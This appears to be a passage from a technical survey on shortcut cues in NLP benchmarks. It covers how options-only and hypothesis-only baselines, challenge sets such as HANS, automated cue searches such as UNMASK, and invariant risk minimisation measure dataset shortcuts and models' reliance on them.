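A low PVI can have several causes. Some of the hardest examples have wrong labels. CoLA labels "Cynthia chewed." as unacceptable, although *chew* doesn't need an object, and BERT's PVI for this sentence is −3.51 bits. SNLI labels "The woman is not laughing." as entailed by a premise that describes a woman laughing, and the PVI of that pair is −7.90 bits. BERT also fails on some examples with correct labels. SNLI correctly labels "Women are playing ping pong." as entailed by a premise about women playing table tennis, but the PVI of that pair is −8.71 bits, which means BERT gave the correct label a probability below 0.1%.

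High PVI is ambiguous too, because a shortcut can make an example easy, just as a wrong label can make one hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare two neutral SNLI pairs, one with the hypothesis "The kids are fighting outside." and one with "A group of people are sleeping on Pluto." The second is easier for BERT, probably because its hypothesis is so unusual that much of the answer can be guessed from it.

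Wrong labels can noticeably lower a dataset's average PVI, which is its V-information. If 1% of SNLI's examples had a PVI of −8 bits instead of the average of 1.19, the V-information would fall by 0.09 bits, or nearly 8%. Researchers who compare datasets by V-information should therefore check the lowest-scoring examples by hand before concluding that one task is harder than another.

### Newer models on the same datasets

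Developers of compact text encoders still test them on MNLI, Quora and CoLA. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced one family of these encoders, Ettin. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) lists the scores below for Ettin's 32-million-parameter model, and *UltraBERT* (2026) lists those for the 395-million-parameter model. CoLA scores are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

| Model | MNLI | Quora | CoLA |
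|---|---|---|---|
| Best full-input classifier of Zhu and colleagues | 85% | 89% | – |
| Ettin, 32 million parameters | 83.4% | 91.0% | 57.4 |
| Ettin, 395 million parameters | 91.3% | 93.0% | 71.3 |

The Ettin scores are somewhat optimistic, because the developers tried 160 combinations of training settings per model and reported the best score for each task. *UltraBERT* evaluated the larger model separately and reported nearly the same results, at 90.9%, 93.0% and 71.1. The Quora figures also come from a different split of the data than the one Zhu and colleagues used.

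Better models should raise the loss gaps. A calibrated three-label classifier with 91.3% accuracy has a loss between 0.12 and 0.36 nats, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 at 85%. If the losses stay at about the same point within their ranges, MNLI's gap would rise from 0.68 nats to between 0.77 and 0.85, and Quora's from 0.31 to between 0.37 and 0.40. These are rough estimates because nobody has published the better models' losses.

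The difference between the two datasets would then be 0.40 to 0.45 nats, close to the 0.44-nat difference between their label entropies. This is expected as models improve, because a classifier that gave every correct label a probability of 1 would have zero loss, and the loss gap would equal the shortcut classifier's loss. The score would then depend only on the label entropy and the shortcut. In real datasets, wrong labels and disagreement among annotators keep the loss above zero.

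### Answering current benchmarks from the options alone

Researchers now test general-purpose models largely with other benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. A model given only the answer options, without the question, is equivalent to a hypothesis-only classifier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They used each benchmark's training data where it existed, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

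They report accuracy. The last two columns below give the least information that the options must contain about which one is correct. The calculations use Fano's inequality, as in the earlier example of MNLI's hypotheses, and assume that the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Minimum information, nats | Share of label entropy |
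|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 39% | 0.05 | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 10 | 41% | 0.33 | 14% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34% | 0.21 | 9% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 0.24 | 34% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 4 | 87% | 0.86 | 62% |
| GoldenSwag (revised HellaSwag) | 4 | 93% | 1.06 | 76% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 0.53 | 23% |

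Accuracy is nearly the same on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but the minimum for MMLU-Pro is about seven times as high, because 41% is much further above chance with ten options than 39% is with four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts worse. The same method was right 61% of the time on a version of MMLU in which a language model had generated all the questions and options.

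Although MMLU-Pro has the larger shortcut, its questions can also supply more information beyond the options, up to 1.97 nats compared with 1.34 in MMLU, because its ten options leave more uncertainty to begin with. As with MNLI and Quora, comparing the raw amounts gives a different result from comparing the shares.

GoldenSwag was designed to reduce the problems in HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the answer options do score lower on it. However, Chandak and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, options-only accuracy was higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. The amount of usable information therefore depends on whether the model is only prompted or also fine-tuned. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B's options-only accuracy was 23% with prompting alone and 41% after fine-tuning, which raises the minimum estimate of usable information from 0.07 to 0.33 nats.

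Larger models can do well from the answer options alone, without fine-tuning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the options for 1,000 questions each from ARC (grade-school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA, without the questions themselves. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right. Reasoning step by step before answering improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

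The models' written reasoning suggests that this success does not always come from superficial cues. Some models picked the odd one out or the "messiest" number, but they more often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases for ARC and 77% for MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success with partial input does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark. They treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

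*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for this distinction. Three language models see only the answer options for each question and try to pick the right answer and guess the question. The test flags a shortcut if they answer correctly but another model judges that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the test flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of the questions in each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 31% in HellaSwag and 34% in GoldenSwag.

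These rates are lower than the options-only accuracies suggest, but they also contain errors. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample. Lucky guesses also meet both conditions and are more common with four options than with ten, so the true rates for MMLU and MMLU-Pro may differ even though the measured rates are equal. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of ten models.

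If the answer options reveal the question and the question determines the answer, the options contain information about the label. An information measure includes this information whether or not a model needs real knowledge to extract it. Whether it should count as shortcut information is again a judgment about the task.

### Filtering against one model

A common way to repair a benchmark is to delete the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times, along with nine for which it gave too few readable answers. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the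 25% expected by chance.

Other models still got information from the options. A model can also score higher by picking certain positions more often, so Ovcharov calculated what each model would score from its choice of positions alone and subtracted that.

| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from position habit | Excess, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
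| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

The correction is necessary because a model can favor one option, as Llama 3.1 8B did when it chose A for 92% of the questions. A happened to be correct for 29% of them. Of the eighteen models not used in the filtering, fourteen had an excess of at most 3.1 points, so only the strongest models had a large excess.

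In terms of V-information, filtering removed most of the information that Haiku could use, but by Fano's inequality the remaining options still contain at least 0.16 nats that GPT-5.6 can use. We therefore can't infer much about a stronger model's score from a weaker model's low score. The exam has been public since July 2024, so some of these models may have been trained on it. Ovcharov tested for this by asking models to reproduce hidden wrong options. Models were no better at answering the questions whose wrong options they could reproduce, so memorisation probably does not explain the excess.

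Rewriting the wrong options also failed to bring accuracy to chance. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers from other questions, Sonnet's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The new set is less exploitable than the original, although Ovcharov calls it just as exploitable because someone could invert the model's choices. A person who avoids Sonnet's choice and picks one of the other three at random would be right 27.7% of the time, less than the 38.6% Sonnet scored on the original options. The minimum shortcut information falls from 0.045 to 0.020 nats.

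When models answer without seeing the question, their scores depend more on the format of the options than on the subject. On LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% this way. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so they contain almost no information on their own.

### Results in information units

No one appears to have published options-only results for these benchmarks in nats or bits. The studies above report accuracies, so the amounts here are only minimums. Ovcharov cites a 2026 metric by Cho and colleagues that isolates how much the question contributes to a model's decision, but it is meant for scoring models.

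*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) includes pointwise mutual information among the ways to score each option. This score compares the log-probability of an answer with and without the question, which removes the model's bias towards answers that are likely in any case. The result helps to choose an answer, and it comes closer to measuring how much label information the options or the question contain, but it is not an estimate of that amount.

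Such an estimate would take little new work. Conditional V-information with the options as the baseline requires only the held-out losses of two models, one fine-tuned on the options alone and the other on the options and the question. Chandak and colleagues have already trained the options-only classifiers, so only the models that include the question still need to be trained.

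## Whether shortcut information in a dataset predicts a model's reliance on it

A trained model's reliance on a shortcut is how much its predictions change when someone alters the shortcut and the correct label stays the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude from Quora's low score that models rely more on shortcuts there than on MNLI, but the score describes the dataset and doesn't measure this change. Suppose word overlap and meaning each determine every label in a paraphrase dataset. A classifier that uses only overlap and one that uses only meaning can then give identical predictions for every text, with the same loss, V-information and loss gap. If someone rewrites the texts so that overlap no longer matches meaning, only the overlap classifier fails. Similarly, in experiments by Halder and colleagues, two image datasets had almost the same unique information in the shortcut but worst-group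 accuracies 61 points apart.

To measure reliance, researchers need texts in which the shortcut does not match the label. They can write such texts from scratch (a challenge set), edit a cue out of existing texts, or plant a cue in the training data and reverse it in the test data.

### HANS, a challenge set

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether inference models rely on three faulty rules. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. The subsequence rule also requires those words to form an unbroken string in the premise, and the constituent rule requires them to form a complete phrase or clause. For example, a model using the subsequence rule would wrongly predict that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced." For each rule, HANS has 5,000 pairs on which the rule is right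 and 5,000 on which it is wrong, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI, were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not entailment, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT got 39% right when the hypothesis rearranged the members of a group (for example, the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

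Full word overlap is so rare in MNLI that it provides only about 0.004 nats of label information, yet BERT almost always followed it on the swapped sentences. A model can therefore rely heavily on a cue wherever it occurs, even if the cue has a low score. Training on MNLI also does little to correct this reliance. Of the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can fit them with another shortcut, predicting contradiction from the negation.

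The training data are only part of the explanation. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure, did better than two of the other networks on the subsequence and constituent pairs after the same training. But BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, so it probably has the grammatical information that the swapped sentences require. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors.

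### UNMASK, a search for cues followed by edits

HANS tests rules that its makers already suspected. *UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, describes an automatic procedure that finds candidate cues and then tests whether a trained model uses them:

1. **Propose rules.** GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs gave 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the removal of faulty rules and duplicates.
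2. **Test the rules on the data.** The odds ratio is the odds of a label among texts with the cue, divided by its odds among texts without it. A rule has to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, both on one part of the sample and on a held-out part. The procedure keeps the ten rules that score best on a mixture of odds ratio, precision and coverage.
3. **Screen the model.** Some texts contain the cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. The model has to predict the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue.
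4. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue and keep the label. Code confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer.
5. **Compare predictions.** The cue counts as exploited if the edits lower the model's average probability for the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points, with significance at the 1% level.

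For MNLI, BERT exploited nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six, and each model exploited the same cues in all three training runs. The information column below is calculated from each cue's published precision and coverage, and shows how much the cue reveals about whether a pair has the label it suggests. The drops appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the cues that only BERT exploited.

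| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Information, nats | Drop, points | Edited pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 0.025 | 15.0 | 106 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence shared | entailment | 3.18 | 0.029 | 13.2 | 188 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 0.020 | 11.4 | 141 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 0.021 | 7.9 | 421 | both |
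| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 0.010 | 8.6 | 152 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 0.008 | 11.1 | 93 | both |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are*, then *no* or *none* | contradiction | 5.39 | 0.006 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 0.003 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
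| *And*, *but* or *however*, then *never* or *always* | contradiction | 3.35 | 0.002 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every*, then *never*, *none* or *no* | contradiction | 10.01 | 0.002 | 7.4 | 27 | neither |

The odds ratio predicts these results poorly, since both models exploited the cue with the lowest ratio and neither exploited the cue with the highest. Mutual information predicts them better. The six cues that both models exploited carry at least 0.008 nats, and the other four carry at most 0.006. It would explain this if a model learns frequent cues more readily than rare ones. But rare cues also left fewer pairs to edit, which made an effect harder to detect.

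Removing the cue with the odds ratio of 10.01 lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, well over the 3-point threshold and close to the drop for ordinary negation. The result failed the significance test because it came from only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that such a test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. At the 1% level the procedure requires, the chance is only about 15%, and reliable detection would take roughly 120 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with real non-use, but it is equally consistent with BERT exploiting the cue. The evidence of non-use is stronger for RoBERTa and the *there*-and-*no* cue, where the effect over 78 pairs was almost exactly zero.

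Imperfect edits are another source of error. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had not fully kept the label, for example because *never* had become *rarely*. If a perfect reader dropped the old label completely in 10% of cases, its average probability for that label would fall by 10 points, a larger fall than four of BERT's nine drops. This is a worst case, since all five edits were borderline. Removing three of the cues that affected BERT hardly affected RoBERTa, which was tested on the same edits, so changed labels can't be the main reason for BERT's response to those three. But the edits often removed several cues at once, so the nine cues are not nine separate shortcuts, and each drop is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

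BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same MNLI pairs, so the label information in every shortcut was the same for both. Their accuracies on HANS were very different:

| Part of HANS | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa predicted non-entailment despite the overlap on about half of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, while BERT did so on only about 5%. No score computed from MNLI's texts and labels alone could predict this difference. The verdict "exploited" doesn't show it either, because both models exploited all three overlap cues. Even BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Training BERT alongside a simpler model of the verified cues, and reweighting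 the examples, raised its HANS score to 65.0%, which supports the view that BERT's errors come partly from these cues.

### Words that express the label

In the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, the search found words such as *excellent* and *worst*, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for the editing test, and BERT exploited none of them. In a single training run, the average change in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the label records. They also conclude that the model has learned to ignore these correlations, but this does not follow from the results.

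An edit that removes *excellent* has to leave the review positive, so other words must still express the praise. Suppose a classifier only adds up sentiment words, and a review contains five positive ones that each add 1.5 to the log-odds of "positive". Removing one of them lowers the probability of that label from 0.9994 to 0.9975, a drop of 0.2 percentage points. This classifier would pass the test even though it relies entirely on sentiment words. The null result shows that BERT rarely depends on one of these words when the rest of the text supports the same label, but it doesn't show that BERT uses anything besides sentiment words.

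Another of their experiments suggests that BERT does use this information. When they erased the eight IMDB cues from the model's internal representation with a method called LEACE, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of the model's broader representation of sentiment, but a model that did not use these words should not have lost about 20 points. Joshi and colleagues found a related pattern in small networks trained on synthetic data. A cue that was necessary for the label stayed easy to extract from the network's representation regardless of its correlation with the label, while an irrelevant cue became harder to extract as its correlation weakened.

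A cue's relevance to the task does not guarantee a null result either. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, and insults such as *idiot* express toxicity much as *excellent* expresses praise. When edits removed insults, along with any other listed cues in the same comment, BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by 66.8 points, although the human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label. Long IMDB reviews may repeat their verdict so often that no single word is needed to convey it. SST-2 sentences average only 19 tokens, so the wording that replaced the cue probably matters more there. Reviews in which the cue words are misleading, such as one that calls a film "far from excellent", would be a better test.

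The search also works on preference data, which is used to train and evaluate reward models, the models that score a language model's responses. In RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, a refusal phrase after a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the preferred response. In the benchmark's Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for the rejected response. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on these cues, so the ratios describe only the data. Refusing may also be the correct response to a request for personal information, in which case the refusal phrase, like *excellent*, is not a shortcut.

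### Planted cues and invariant risk minimisation

Planting a cue lets researchers control how much information it carries. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used this approach to compare ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM divides the training data into groups, called environments, in which a shortcut has different strengths. It then minimises

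Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with w = 1,

where the sum runs over the environments, R_e is the loss in environment e, and Φ is the classifier's raw output. The second term is large if an environment's loss would fall when all outputs are scaled up or down. A cue that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other deserves different confidence in each, so relying on it incurs a penalty. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

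They planted or induced three types of shortcut in three datasets: Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles on four topics, and IMDB plot descriptions of thrillers or romances.

- **Label-generated:** a word such as *moon* or *sun*, inserted before common words like *the*, matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data it never matches.
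- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports that variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, and always in the test data.
- **Selection bias:** no word is added. The researchers choose texts so that an existing feature (the star rating for Amazon, text length for the others) fits the label in 70% or 90% of cases, and in none of the test cases.

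Both methods trained only a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and kept DistilBERT's weights fixed. The table gives accuracy on the test data with the reversed shortcut, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Type of shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
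| Selection bias | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, but it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data where the shortcut still held. Its advantage may be slightly overstated, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy under the reversed shortcut. Still, the two methods trained the same type of classifier on the same texts and labels, so the difference in reliance came from the training objective alone.

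Over both environments, the label-generated cue is right 80% of the time, so it gives 0.193 nats of information about the label when there are two labels and at least 0.67 nats in AG News, which has four. The cue is more informative in AG News even as a share of label entropy, but models trained in the ordinary way relied on it less there. News topics are probably easy to predict from DistilBERT's representation, which makes the planted word less useful.

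Other results support this explanation. The researchers increased the share of corrupted training labels from zero to 25% while keeping the cue's match with the recorded labels the same. Ordinary accuracy under reversal fell from 41% to 6% on Amazon and from 81% to 31% on AG News. Reliance on the shortcut rose as the rest of the text became less useful, even though the shortcut part of the label information stayed constant. In a set of biographies where gender predicted profession equally well for every pair of professions, accuracy under reversal averaged 28% for similar pairs, such as physician and nurse, and 58% for dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse.

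Making a cue more frequent increases a model's reliance on it less than the added information would suggest. In another experiment, Morgan Freeman's name marked mostly positive IMDB reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly negative ones. When the names appeared in 5% of the training reviews, they carried about 0.021 nats, and a misleading name lowered ordinary accuracy by 18.6 points. The drop was 16.0 points at 10% and 29.1 points at 25%, where the names carried five times as much information as at 5%.

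### How easily a model can extract each feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether a model prefers the feature that is easier to extract. They measured ease by the description length of each feature's values, which is shorter for a feature that a model learns quickly. The relative extractability of the task feature is

MDL(shortcut) / MDL(task feature),

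so a higher value means that the task feature is easier to learn compared with the shortcut.

In their basic training sets, half of the examples had both features and half had neither, so the two features carried exactly the same label information and a model could use either one. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the examples with ones that had the shortcut but not the task feature. These examples are evidence against the shortcut, and the researchers tested how many a model needed before it stopped making errors on such cases.

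In one experiment on sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the task feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, 0.1% counterexamples were enough for a small recurrent network to rely on the task feature instead of the shortcut. Another task feature, whether the first and last numbers were equal, had a description length about a thousand times that of the shortcut. With this feature, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

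Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with 20 sets of generated English sentences, asking models to recognise the grammatical ones. In one set, grammatical sentences had verbs that agreed with their subjects, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. Across the 20 sets, models tended to need fewer counterexamples when relative extractability was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the task feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even if nothing in the training data favoured it over the shortcut. They note that these results don't show the relationship is causal, because they didn't change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

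*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an earlier result on images in which a model relied on a feature linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive nonlinear one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same kind of bias in models that learn from rewards instead of labels.

Pretraining affects reliance by making some features easier to extract than others, which may be why RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS. *Think Twice* (2023) reports that question-answering models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, with some exceptions. But the benefit depends on the shortcut. In the *UNMASK* experiments on CivilComments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst group of comments, defined by label and the identity mentioned, was 55.7%, compared with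 59.0% for BERT.

*Think Twice* also warns against inferring a model's reliance on shortcuts from its accuracy on a new dataset. Models trained on these new datasets still showed more bias than people did, so a method can raise accuracy on new data without removing the shortcut.

### Partial-input baselines as evidence about models

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argue that a low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A shortcut may be visible only in the full input. For example, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis cannot be computed from the hypothesis alone. A dataset could therefore have hypothesis-only accuracy at chance and still let a model score well by using the heuristics that HANS tests for.

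A high score also does not establish that a model relies on the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, started from examples that a simple word-counting model or a partial-input model had labelled correctly. They rewrote the context to change the correct label, but kept the sentence containing the suspected cues. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which places the girl in a lush green field. The new premise puts her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer in both cases.

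Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits to SNLI pairs and 300 to examples from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A full-input RoBERTa model got about 73% of the edited SNLI pairs right and 75% to 76% of the others. It therefore usually followed the new context, even though the hypothesis alone had been enough for 70% accuracy on the original SNLI test. But the model had scored higher on that test, at 91%, and it got only 42% right among the edited pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might ignore the context.

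In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that whether models rely on shortcuts depends on the dataset. Their automatic test replaces the premise with one from another pair chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the correct answer. They counted how often a model changed its prediction on pairs it had first labelled entailment or contradiction. On MNLI, fine-tuned models changed only 47% to 82% of these predictions. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset with a weaker hypothesis-only baseline, the models changed at least 97%.

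Models thus usually used the whole input when partial-input scores were low, but high scores did not predict much about whether models relied on shortcuts. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points above always guessing the most common answer, a wider margin than on MNLI, yet full-input models passed the swap test over 95% of the time. Reliance could also change without affecting ordinary accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired MNLI examples to the training data, T5-large's score on the swap test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%.

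The swap test can miss a model's reliance on word overlap. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that predicts entailment from overlap will change its answer after the swap and do well on the test. For the same reason, the test can't settle Zhu and colleagues' claim about Quora. GPT-3 scored almost perfectly on the test with Quora's questions, but a model that used only the words the questions share could do the same.
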